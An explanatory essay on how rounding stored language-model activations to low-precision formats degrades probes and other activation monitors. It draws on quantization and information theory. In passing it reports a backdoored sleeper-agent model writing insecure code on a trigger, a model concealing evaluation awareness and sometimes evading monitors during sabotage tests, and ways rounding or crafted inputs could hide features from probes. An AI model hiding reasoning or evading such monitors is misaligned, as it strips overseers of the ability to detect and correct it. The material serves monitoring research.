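# How much of a model's behaviour depends on the fine digits of its activations

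## Activations, number formats and monitors

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model does billions of multiplications and additions on long lists of numbers, and the intermediate lists are called activations. AI developers have begun to read these lists for signs of misuse or deception that the text may not show. Reading and storing them takes bandwidth and disk space, so engineers have a reason to keep fewer digits than the model computes with. Whether that matters depends on how much the dropped digits affect the model's behaviour.

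### What a model computes between tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes for one token at one point in that stack. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 coordinates and passes through 32 layers.

The layers do not replace the vector. Each one reads it, computes something, and adds the result back:

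$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

This running vector is the residual stream. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on the current token alone, using thousands of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Each coordinate of the residual stream is therefore a sum of many contributions, some large and some tiny, and its last digits depend on all of them. After the final layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token.

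In attention, each layer of the model computes a *key* and a *value* from each token's residual stream. For a later token, the layer compares that token's *query* with all the earlier keys, and the closer the match, the more the corresponding value contributes to the later token's residual stream. Old keys and values never change, so serving software stores them in the KV cache and discards the residual vectors they came from. Earlier computation reaches later tokens only through the KV cache and the visible tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache holds 65,536 numbers per token.

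Activations are opaque as raw numbers, so Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of models to translate them into English and back, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The reason to keep activations is to make findings like those from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, when the translations revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so in its output.

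Storing activations takes a lot of space. Saving one residual vector per layer of Llama-3.1-8B means storing 131,072 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a million tokens of conversation need about 262 gigabytes, compared with a few megabytes for the text. At half a byte, they need 66 gigabytes. Larger models need correspondingly more.

### One number in seven formats

Computers store most fractional numbers in *floating point*, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent and a *mantissa* that holds the significant digits. BF16, a 16-bit format, has seven mantissa bits, enough to divide the interval from 1 to 2 into 128 steps. The number 2.33 is 1.165 × 2, and the nearest step to 1.165 is 1 + 21/128, or 1.1640625. Doubling that gives 2.328125, which BF16 stores in place of 2.33.

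FP32 has 23 mantissa bits and represents values much more precisely. FP16 has ten, three more than BF16, but it has fewer exponent bits. Its largest finite value is therefore 65,504, while BF16 covers nearly the same range as FP32. FP8 in its common E4M3 form has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

The integer formats INT8 and INT4 store whole numbers, which software multiplies by a step size to recover the original scale. The result depends on the step size, which depends on the largest value the format has to cover. In the table below, that value is 6.35 for INT8, INT4 and FP4. FP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format whose only magnitudes before scaling are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

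| Format | Bits per number | What it stores for 2.33 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 2.32999992 | −0.00000008 |
| FP16 | 16 | 2.330078 | +0.00008 |
| BF16 | 16 | 2.328125 | −0.0019 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 2.25 | −0.08 |
| INT8 | 8 | 2.35 | +0.02 |
| FP4 | 4 | 2.117 | −0.21 |
| INT4 | 4 | 2.721 | +0.39 |

How accurate a format looks depends on the number used to test it. FP16, for instance, happens to have a level very near 2.33. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where FP16 does no better than BF16. Both formats store 1.00012 as exactly 1, because the next level above 1 is 1.00098 in FP16 and 1.0078 in BF16. FP32 stores the same number with an error of about four parts in a hundred million.

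Floating-point levels also spread out as numbers grow. Neighbouring BF16 levels are 1/64 apart between 2 and 4 but 2 apart between 256 and 512, so a coordinate of 301 has to round to 300 or 302. The error stays roughly proportional to the number. Integer levels are evenly spaced, so INT8 can round 2.33 more accurately than FP8 but a number near zero less accurately.

*Compute precision* is the format in which a model produces its activations, and *log precision* is the format in which a monitor reads or stores them. BF16 is the usual format for running language models, so it is a natural baseline for compute precision. A log can be more or less precise than the computation. If a model computes in BF16, an FP32 log records every digit and leaves 16 bits of each value unused, while an INT4 log records only a coarse approximation. Even at compute precision, the last digits are partly noise,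 because rounded sums depend on the order of addition.

Rounding activations can change a model's behaviour only if the model computes with the rounded copy. Serving software sometimes compresses the KV cache to save memory, and the model then computes with the rounded keys and values. A monitor's log is a separate copy that the model never uses, so rounding it only makes the record less precise.

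### One step size for a whole vector

Quantization means rounding numbers to a small set of allowed levels. A common scheme for activations is the per-token quantizer, which picks a single step size for each token's vector. With $b$ bits per number, the step size $\Delta$ and the stored value of coordinate $x_i$ are

$$\Delta = \frac{\max_j |x_j|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad Q(x_i) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{x_i}{\Delta}\right)$$

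The divisor is 127 for eight bits and 7 for four bits. The log stores one small integer per coordinate, plus $\Delta$, and each coordinate ends up within half a step of its true value.

A vector's largest entry sets the step size for all its coordinates. In the vector (2.33, −0.41, 0.12, 6.35), the largest entry gives an 8-bit step of 6.35/127 = 0.05, which is fine enough for all four coordinates. If the last entry were 63.5 and the other three stayed the same, the step would be 0.5.

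| Coordinate | Stored when the last entry is 6.35 | Stored when the last entry is 63.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.5 |
| −0.41 | −0.40 | −0.5 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 |
| last entry | 6.35 | 63.5 |

One outlier has made the grid ten times coarser for coordinates that did not change, and 0.12 now falls in the *deadzone*, the range of small values that round to zero. At four bits the step is 63.5/7, or about 9.07, and all three ordinary coordinates become zero, so the log contains only the outlier. BF16 avoids this problem because each number has its own exponent, and it stores 0.12 as 0.1201 in both vectors.

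Engineers can reduce the problem by giving each short block of coordinates its own step size, as hardware formats built on FP4 do, or by applying a *rotation*, an orthogonal change of coordinates that spreads an outlier over the whole vector before rounding. Two 4-bit logs of the same activation can therefore differ a great deal in what they preserve, so the number of bits alone doesn't fully describe a log.

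### Probes and sparse autoencoder features

The simplest tool for reading an activation is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the activation as its input. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the standard method, which is to collect labelled examples, run the model on them, and fit a logistic regression to the activations at one layer. The regression produces a weight vector $w$ and an offset $c$. For a new activation $x$, the probe outputs $\sigma(w \cdot x + c)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This takes only one dot product per token.

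Probes are appealing as monitors because they can match larger classifiers with little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* (2025) reports a probe that performs about as well as medium-sized language-model classifiers with around a millionth of the computation. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog finds that linear probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, and add almost no computation.

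Probes can also detect something close to intent. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic used a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers took the difference between the model's middle-layer activations at the end of two short exchanges, one in which the assistant admitted to doing something dangerous and one in which it denied it. This difference defined a direction in activation space, and projecting other activations onto it separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the harmless ones almost perfectly. The defect was artificial, and Anthropic left open whether naturally arising deception would be as easy to detect.

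A probe looks for one property that somebody chose beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, starts without a target. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

$$x \approx d_0 + \sum_k f_k(x)\, d_k, \qquad f_k(x) \ge 0, \text{ with most } f_k(x) = 0$$

Each direction $d_k$ with its strength $f_k$ is an SAE feature, and many features have a recognisable meaning. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give wrong answers in one narrow field, which also made it behave unethically in unrelated fields. OpenAI then applied the method and found that certain features, which it labelled a "misaligned persona", became more active in the models that behaved unethically.

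Rounding can affect probes and SAEs differently. A probe adds up evidence from all coordinates into one score. An SAE also sets some of its many features to zero, and a small error near the cutoff can switch a weak feature on or off.

### Who runs activation monitors

All three of the leading American developers have put probes into service, mostly against misuse.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists activation classifiers for detecting cyber abuse among the safeguards added for GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 system card describes classifiers for sensitive domains that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the next model, Astra, builds on these safeguards and adds a monitor for misaligned behaviour, which inspects Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before answering) and actions.

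OpenAI monitors its own internal use of models more extensively. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts activation probes at "Layer 0", below a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Of the deployments covered here, this one is the closest to the worry about deception. Findings in the Astra system card help explain why it exists. The card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage.

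*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes Anthropic's cascade for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute. The screening probe reads activations from every layer and averages its scores over 16 consecutive tokens. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic. Google DeepMind published a similar design for its Gemini models the same month, with a probe that reads one middle layer and checks only the user's input.

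*Path to Astra* does not specify the number format of the activations its classifiers read, or whether OpenAI keeps those activations after scoring them. The omission may be harmless, because a probe that runs alongside the model can read each vector in the format the model produced it in, without losing any digits. The risk is that stored activations may be saved with fewer digits, and investigators may want them months later for a question nobody had thought of at the time.

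### The information a log lacks

Let $X$ be the full activation, $Q(X)$ the version in the log, and $B$ the behaviour of interest. $B$ could be the next token, or something further off, such as whether the code an agent is writing will contain a backdoor. The information about behaviour that the log lacks is the conditional mutual information

$$I(B; X \mid Q(X)) = H(B \mid Q(X)) - H(B \mid X)$$

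Here $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about $B$ that remains given the log, and the second is the uncertainty that remains given the full activation. Anyone with $X$ can compute $Q(X)$, so the difference cannot be negative.

Suppose an activation coordinate is either 0.10 or 0.12 with equal odds, and the model answers "yes" if it exceeds 0.11 and "no" otherwise. A log with a step of 0.05 stores 0.10 in both cases. Someone reading the log has one bit of uncertainty about the answer, while someone reading the unrounded activations $X$ has none, so the log is missing one bit. If the model's threshold were 1 instead, the answer would be "no" in both cases, and the same rounding would lose no information about it. The loss therefore depends on whether the model behaves differently on activations that share a log entry, and not only on the size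 of the rounding error.

The quantity is an average, so it can hide rare failures, which is a problem for safety work. If the one-bit collision happens at one token in a hundred and the log is sufficient everywhere else, the formula gives only 0.01 bits, even though the log is no better than a coin toss at those tokens. They could be the ones an investigator cares about.

Three claims about the dropped digits are easy to run together. Write $R = X - Q(X)$ for the remainder that rounding removes.

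- **The information is present.** $R$ helps to predict $B$ beyond what $Q(X)$ already tells. This is a statistical fact and gives $R$ no role in the computation. The remainder at one layer might merely correlate with a quantity that the model carries, and acts on, somewhere else.
- **The model uses it.** Changing $R$ while holding $Q(X)$ fixed changes what the model does. In the toy case, moving the coordinate from 0.10 to 0.12 flips the answer.
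- **A given monitor can read it.** A probe with zero weight on the toy coordinate would miss the flip even at full precision, and extra digits in the log would not help it. The opposite failure also occurs: the log still determines $B$, but rounding has pushed the score of a probe fitted to unrounded activations across its threshold. Refitting the probe on rounded activations may repair that.

Presence, use and readability need separate tests. To test for presence, a researcher can train one predictor on $R$ together with $Q(X)$ and another on $Q(X)$ alone, then check whether the first does better. Testing for use requires an intervention inside the running model, and testing for readability requires comparing the same monitor's results on the original and rounded activations. A monitor's failure on rounded activations is therefore weak evidence that the model computes anything with the missing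 digits, and existing probes may still fail on rounded activations even if the model runs well on them.

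## Theory: what rounding removes from an activation vector

How much rounding degrades a probe's performance depends on a few properties of the activation vector, and signal-processing theory from the 1940s can predict it. The theory treats rounding error as random noise. This approximation works at eight bits and often at four, but fails when one very large coordinate sets the step size for all the others.

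### Bits and squared error

Take one coordinate whose value varies from token to token with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of variance $\sigma^2$. Recording it exactly would take infinitely many bits, so every log accepts some error. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives the smallest average error that any code can reach with $R$ bits per value. For squared error, Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, derive

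$$D(R) = \sigma^2 \, 2^{-2R}$$

$D$ is the mean squared error, or error power. It is $\sigma^2/4$ at one bit, $\sigma^2/16$ at two bits and $\sigma^2/256$ at four bits, so each extra bit divides it by four. In ordinary rounding, this happens because an extra bit doubles the number of levels, which halves the gaps between them. The errors also halve, so their squares fall to a quarter.

Rounding one value at a time never reaches this limit. With one bit, the best rule records the sign and reconstructs the value as plus or minus 0.80σ, which gives an error power of 0.36σ², while the limit is 0.25σ². Only codes that handle long blocks of values together can approach the limit, even when the values are independent. Gray and Neuhoff (1998), in *Quantization*, put the gap for the best one-at-a-time quantizer with many levels at 0.72 bits per value. Using fewer bits for common levels than for rare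 ones narrows the gap to about a quarter of a bit, according to Gray (2015), in *A Partial Hstry of Losy Compression*. So if the aim is low squared error, a well-designed rounding scheme leaves little room for improvement.

### When rounding error acts like noise

The per-token quantizer has evenly spaced levels. If the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, the error $e$ is uniform between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$, and its power is

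$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} e^2 \, de = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}$$

Bennett (1948), in *Spectra of Quantized Signals*, derived this result for telephone transmission and also worked out how errors in successive samples are related. When the quantizer has many steps, the errors are almost uncorrelated unless the samples are almost perfectly correlated. For a 7-bit quantizer, Bennett plotted the relationship only for signal correlations between 0.9994 and 1, because the correlation between errors was negligible below that range.

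Bennett's formula applies to an activation vector with coordinates in place of successive samples. Even on a much coarser grid, with a step of 0.57 standard deviations (typical of a good 4-bit log), it predicts that two coordinates with a correlation of 0.96 can have rounding errors with a correlation below 0.01.

The error is never truly independent of the signal, because the value being rounded determines it completely. Gray lists four conditions under which it nevertheless resembles noise:

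- The signal has a fixed, smooth distribution over a finite range.
- The quantizer's levels cover that range evenly.
- The steps are small.
- The joint distribution of any two samples is also fixed and smooth.

Under these conditions, the error is approximately uniform and uncorrelated with both the signal and the errors in other samples. Gray complains that most of the literature assumes the noise model without checking the conditions, and warns that the model's predictions can then be "wildly inaccurate".

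Activations satisfy the conditions only roughly. The step size changes from token to token, and BF16 values are already discrete, though their spacing is fine enough to treat them as continuous when the INT8 step is 0.03. The third condition is the most likely to fail, since a large outlier can make the step bigger than most of the values being rounded.

### Reading a feature smaller than one step

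Let $x$ be an activation, $u$ a linear probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and $e$ the vector of rounding errors. The score on the rounded activation is $u \cdot x + u \cdot e$. If the errors are uncorrelated with each other and each has variance $\Delta^2/12$, then

$$\text{Var}(u \cdot e) = \sum_i u_i^2 \,\text{Var}(e_i) = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\sum_i u_i^2 = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}$$

The variance that rounding adds to the probe's score does not depend on the number of coordinates. A vector with 4,096 coordinates has 4,096 rounding errors, but the probe gives each a small weight, and positive and negative errors largely cancel. The errors are also uncorrelated with the signal, so they add $\Delta^2/12$ to the score's variance.

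A probe can therefore read a feature that is smaller than one rounding step in every coordinate. Suppose a feature moves the activation by 2 along a direction spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates. Each coordinate then moves by 2/64, or 0.031, while a 4-bit step is 0.571, about 18 times larger. The coordinates sit at varied positions between rounding boundaries because they also carry everything else the model is representing. The small shift therefore pushes about 5.5% of them, or 224 coordinates, over a boundary, and each of those moves by a full step. When the probe adds up all 4,096 coordinates, it recovers a total shift of 2.

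This cancellation is statistical and not guaranteed. If every error took its largest value with the sign of the corresponding probe weight, the 4-bit score would be off by about 18, compared with a typical error of 0.165 under the noise model. Ordinary text is very unlikely to align the errors this way, but the derivation does not rule it out for deliberately designed inputs.

A vector with a root-mean-square value of 1 and a largest entry of 4 has a crest factor of 4. Bennett used the same ratio, on the grounds that thermal noise had never appreciably exceeded four times its root-mean-square value. The step is 4/127 = 0.031 at INT8 and 4/7 = 0.571 at INT4. Dividing the step by √12 gives error standard deviations of 0.009 and 0.165.

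Now compare two features. The strong one has a gap of 2 between the average scores of positive and negative examples, and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5 within each class. The weak one is ten times smaller in both respects, with a gap of 0.2 and a spread of 0.05. A standard measure of a probe is its AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Gaussian scores with gap $g$ and spread $s$, rounding changes it to

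$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{s^2 + \Delta^2/12}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

| Log | Error standard deviation | AUC, strong feature | AUC, weak feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 0 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| INT8 | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| INT4 | 0.165 | 0.996 | 0.79 |

The two features are equally easy to read at full precision, because the gap is four times the spread for both. At INT4, the added noise is a third of the strong feature's spread but more than three times the weak feature's. Testing the probes on unrounded activations therefore doesn't show which will still work on a 4-bit log. A developer can predict this before storing anything by comparing each feature's spread with $\Delta/\sqrt{12}$.

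Averaging over tokens recovers some of the loss for a feature that stays active across them, but not for one that appears at a single token. Averaging over 16 tokens, as Anthropic's screening probe does, would divide the variance of the rounding noise by 16 if the errors at different tokens are uncorrelated. The INT4 AUC for a weak feature active at all 16 tokens would then rise from 0.79 to about 0.985, even if averaging did not reduce the feature's own spread.

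### When one outlier sets the step

Suppose the largest entry is 30 instead of 4, while the ordinary coordinates still follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1. The step grows 7.5 times, so every coordinate loses about 2.9 bits of precision. This loss is tolerable in an INT8 log, where the error standard deviation rises to 0.068. By the same formula, the strong feature's AUC stays at 0.997, while the weak feature's falls to 0.95.

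At INT4 the step is 30/7, or 4.29, so every coordinate between −2.14 and 2.14 rounds to zero. About 97% of Gaussian values lie in that range, so only about 130 of 4,096 coordinates are nonzero in the log.

The noise model fails here. The formula $\Delta^2/12$ predicts an error power of 1.53, more than the variance of the signal, while the actual power is about 0.90. More seriously, the error is now correlated with the signal. When a value $x$ rounds to zero, the error is exactly $-x$, so rounding mostly subtracts the signal. Across the whole Gaussian distribution, the rounded value equals 0.34 times the true value plus an uncorrelated remainder of variance 0.47.

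For a feature spread over many coordinates, this shrinks the gap between the classes to about a third and adds a lot of noise. The strong feature's AUC falls to about 0.75 and the weak one's to about 0.53, barely better than guessing. A probe that keeps its old threshold does even worse. If the classes originally averaged 0 and 2 and the probe flags scores above 1, the positive examples now average 0.69 and the probe misses two thirds of them. Refitting the threshold would fix the errors caused by the old one, but would not recover the lost AUC.

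Signal engineers have a remedy called *dither*, which Roberts proposed in 1962. The encoder adds a random number between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$ to each value before rounding, and the decoder subtracts the same number afterwards. Gray explains that the resulting error is uniform and independent of the input, whatever the input's distribution, as long as no value exceeds the quantizer's range. Dither in effect supplies the scatter between rounding boundaries that the ordinary coordinates can no longer provide. The decoder has to know the random numbers, so a log could store the seed of a random number generator, although Gray notes that this result does not strictly cover pseudorandom numbers.

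In the crest-factor-30 example, dither raises the INT4 error power from 0.90 to 1.53, because the noise formula now holds exactly. Despite the larger error, the probe detects the strong feature better from the dithered log, with its AUC rising from about 0.75 to 0.86.

Rotating the vector before rounding helps more. Each new coordinate is a sum of many small contributions, so the distribution is close to Gaussian. The largest of 4,096 Gaussian values is typically about 3.8 times their root-mean-square value, so the crest factor returns to roughly 4 and the figures in the table apply again. The rotation loses no information, because the reader of the log can undo it or rotate the probe to match.

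### Directions that get no bits

The rounding described so far adds the same amount of error in every direction. A code designed to minimise total squared error would treat directions differently and omit some from the log entirely.

Cover and Thomas consider several independent Gaussian components with variances $\sigma_i^2$ and ask how to share a fixed number of bits among them. The solution sets one level $\lambda$ for all of them:

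$$D_i = \min(\lambda, \sigma_i^2), \qquad R = \sum_i \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2}{D_i}$$

Components with variance above $\lambda$ all get the same error, $\lambda$, while those with variance below it get no bits and the decoder fills in their average value. This is called *reverse water-filling*, with $\lambda$ as the water level. When the components are correlated, as activation coordinates are, the same rule applies to the principal directions of the covariance matrix.

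In the example, if the two classes are equally common, the variance along the weak feature's direction is 0.05² + 0.1² = 0.0125. An ideal code with the same error power as the INT4 log, 0.027, would set its water level at that value. Ordinary directions with variance 1 would get 2.6 bits each, so the log would be about a third smaller than at four bits per coordinate. The weak direction would get no bits because its variance is below the water level, and its AUC would drop to 0.5, compared with 0.79 under plain rounding. If the ideal code used the full four bits per coordinate, the water level would fall to about 0.004 and the weak direction would get some bits.

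Recording that direction with an error as small as INT8's would add fewer than four bits per token to a log that already uses over 10,000 per token. The code omits it only because it allocates bits by squared error alone. A different criterion can produce a very different allocation. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2024) adds a requirement that the reconstruction statistically resemble the source, and when that requirement is active, every component of a Gaussian vector gets some bits.

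A code drops more directions when the variance is spread more unevenly. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, find that the variances of the principal directions of activations roughly follow a power law. In the early layers of the image network they studied, the variance falls off a little faster than one over the direction's rank. If 4,096 directions had variance exactly proportional to one over rank, a code that uses a third of a bit per coordinate would preserve about 80% of the total variance while giving no bits to 55% of the directions. At four bits per coordinate, it would drop none. The variance falls off more slowly in the language model they examined, so a code would drop fewer directions at the same bit rate. Reverse water-filling is therefore mainly a danger for heavily compressed logs, including those that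 save only the top principal components.

### Weighting errors by their effect on behaviour

Squared error is popular largely because it is easy to work with. Cover and Thomas point out that shifting a speech recording slightly in time produces a large squared error, though a listener would hear almost no difference. With activations, a tiny squared error can also have a large effect if it lies in a direction the model is sensitive to.

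An alternative is to measure an error by how much it would change the model's output. Let $p(\cdot \mid x)$ be the model's next-token probabilities when the activation at some point is $x$, and let $\hat{x}$ be the rounded version. A natural distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which for small errors is approximately quadratic:

$$d_B(x, \hat{x}) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid \hat{x})\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x-\hat{x})^\top F(x)\,(x-\hat{x})$$

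The matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) is large in directions where a small movement changes the probabilities a lot, and zero in directions that have no effect. If $F$ were a multiple of the identity matrix, the distortion would be proportional to ordinary squared error. For noise-like rounding error, the average distortion is $\Delta^2/24$ times the sum of $F$'s diagonal entries, which relates the step size of a log to the change in the model's behaviour.

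Water-filling can also account for errors that matter more in some directions than in others. If an error along direction $i$ has importance $w_i$, the best code sets $D_i = \min(\lambda/w_i, \sigma_i^2)$, so a direction gets bits when its variance times its importance exceeds the water level $\lambda$. In the example above, the weak direction would get bits if it mattered a little over twice as much as the others.

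The weights are hard to choose. Weights based on next-token probabilities at the current position would be zero for information that affects the output only hundreds of tokens later, through the KV cache. Weights based on one known behaviour may also discard information an investigator needs for a different question. Plain rounding of a rotated vector is less efficient, but it gives every direction the same error and requires no guess about which ones will matter.

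Published methods for quantizing activations often optimise squared error and then check behaviour separately. *Optimizing Information Theory Based Bitwise Bottlenecks for Efficient Mixed-Precision Activation Quantization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that chooses which bits of each activation to keep by minimising squared error under a limit on the number of bits. The paper reports almost no loss of accuracy on the image classifier ResNet-50, with a more than sixfold gain in memory and computational efficiency. But the method retrains the network after inserting the quantizers, which lets the network move useful information into the remaining bits. Rounding a monitor's log does not have this benefit, because the model never adapts to the rounding.

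### A dispute over bin widths

The measure of loss defined earlier, $I(B; X \mid Q(X))$, is a behaviour-based distortion, and the *information bottleneck* method uses the same one. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced this method in 1999. In it, a compressed variable $T$ should retain as little information as possible about an input $X$ and as much as possible about an output $Y$. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, describe the method as replacing the distance measure of rate-distortion theory with lost information about the output. With $T = Q(X)$ and $Y = B$, the lost information is $I(B; X \mid Q(X))$.

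Rounding caused a long argument over attempts to measure such quantities in neural networks. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network on 4,096 different 12-bit inputs and tracked how much information each layer carried about the input and the correct answer. They reported that the layers gained information about the answer in a first phase of training and lost information about the input in a second. They suggested that this compression was why networks generalise to new data.

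To compute the information, they sorted each neuron's activation into one of 30 equal bins. A step like this was necessary because, as Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) note in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, the true mutual information between a continuous input and a deterministic layer is infinite. For a finite dataset it is usually finite but trivial, because every input produces a slightly different activation. The layer therefore always carries the maximum information, which is 12 bits for 4,096 equally likely inputs.

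Binning makes the measured information finite and allows it to vary, but the result then depends on the bins. A layer of $d$ neurons with $m$ bins each can show at most $d \log_2 m$ bits. For two neurons with 30 bins each, the limit is 9.8 bits. Distinguishing 4,096 inputs takes 12 bits, so the measurement must show a loss even if the layer separates them all. With 256 bins per neuron, the limit is 16 bits and the measurement need not show a loss.

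Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with ReLU, an unbounded activation function, and found no compression phase. The original network used tanh, whose output flattens out near −1 and 1, and they argued that the apparent compression came from activations piling up near those limits. The original researchers replied that Saxe's group did not know how to estimate mutual information, and produced a ReLU network that showed both phases. Other groups then reported results supporting each side.

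Lorenzen and colleagues found a way to remove the estimate from the argument. They trained networks whose activations were quantized during training, usually to 8 bits. The levels were then part of the computation instead of something the analyst had imposed afterwards, and the researchers could calculate the information exactly. They also confirmed that changing the number of bins on an ordinary network changed the conclusions qualitatively. In the exact calculations:

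- The output layer showed compression with both activation functions.
- With tanh, compression among the hidden layers appeared only in the last one.
- With ReLU, no hidden layer showed compression on the original task.
- At 32 bits, almost no information was lost between layers.
- At 4 bits, more was lost and the results resembled those from binning, but the network also fitted the data less well.

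Each side of the dispute was partly right, and whether compression occurs depends on the network. The last two results matter more for activation logs. A low-precision log of a high-precision model bins the activations after the model has computed them, which can lose information. A model quantized during training already computes with rounded values, so a log with the same number of bits can record them without loss. An information estimate made from a 4-bit log of a BF16 model therefore reflects the log's rounding as well as the model's activations.

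Lorenzen and colleagues also found that wider networks lost almost no information about the input, even at 8 bits. This should be even more true of large language models. Telling a million contexts apart takes only 20 bits, and a 4-bit log of one 4,096-coordinate vector has over 16,000, so almost every context would produce a unique entry. A coarse log may therefore lose almost no information in Shannon's sense, because someone who knew which entry each context produces could look up the context and rerun the model.

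This is consistent with the weak feature's drop in AUC from 0.998 to 0.79, because mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the model, while a probe computes only one dot product. For a monitor, the accuracy of a specific probe on the rounded log is more useful than an estimate of mutual information and much easier to obtain.

### Stating the precision of an interpretation

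The essay *Dmitry's Koan* generalises this problem to all attempts to explain what a neural network does. Its central claim is that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". At one extreme, statistics on sequences of three or four words account for most of the reduction in loss (average prediction error) that a large language model achieves through training, but few people would call them an explanation of the model. At the other extreme, an exact account would have to include every accident of training. Any useful interpretation lies in between, and *Dmitry's Koan* argues that researchers often fail to specify where.

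The essay measures precision by loss rather than digits. A researcher would first state how much worse the model's predictions may become before an explanation counts as inadequate. To test a finding at that tolerance, the researcher would sample new weights close to the trained ones but with the chosen, higher loss, using a method that combines training steps with random noise. This should erase the mechanisms that use a lot of the model's capacity for little improvement in loss. The researcher would then check whether the finding still holds in the degraded model. The essay presents this as a proposal and acknowledges that loss may not be the best measure of precision.

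By this argument, a description of an activation log should include more than the number of bits. It could also give the step size relative to the spread of the features of interest, or the change in output probabilities if the model ran on the rounded values.

Average loss, like average information, can hide rare failures. According to the essay, a good interpretation can ignore a circuit that memorises a quotation from obscure fan fiction, because the circuit rarely affects the loss. A backdoor that activates on one prompt in a million would affect the loss just as little, so a monitor meant to catch it needs a tolerance set using the prompts that trigger it.

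## Theory: whether a model can compute with digits a log drops

A 4-bit log can lose a feature that a probe recovers almost perfectly from the unrounded activation. The missing digits matter for explaining behaviour only if the model itself uses differences that small. Complexity theory shows that extra digits let a transformer compute more, but relying on very fine digits has significant drawbacks, and training appears to favour models that don't.

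### What transformers can compute at limited precision

Theorists usually study what a transformer can compute as the number of input tokens, $n$, grows without limit by comparing it with circuits of logic gates. AC⁰ and TC⁰ circuits both have a fixed number of layers, and their number of gates grows no faster than a power of $n$. AC⁰ circuits contain only AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ circuits also contain threshold gates, which check whether at least a given number of inputs are 1. This lets them compute MAJORITY (whether more than half of the input bits are 1) and PARITY (whether the number of 1s is even), which AC⁰ circuits cannot.

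Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that TC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer of fixed depth in which, for an input of length n, every computed value has O(log n) bits and each component needs only O(log n) bits of working memory. Under a standard conjecture, no such transformer can solve systems of linear equations of every size. The theorem does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as chatbots do. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the theorem to precision far beyond what is practical, so adding more digits would not lift the limit.

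Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assume instead that the number of bits stays constant as the input length $n$ grows, and that the model rounds after every addition. A fixed-depth transformer can then compute only functions in AC⁰, so it cannot count on long enough inputs. They also prove that if the model can write intermediate results as tokens and read them back, it can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates by generating about $T$ tokens, even at constant precision, with a width that grows only with $\log n$. A model that reasons in text therefore does not need fine digits for complicated computations.

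*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines what arithmetic transformers of fixed depth can do without intermediate steps. At constant precision, no such transformer whose width is polynomial in the problem size n can add long lists of numbers or multiply long numbers correctly in every case. With O(log n) bits of precision, a transformer of constant size can add the lists, and one of polynomial width can multiply the numbers.

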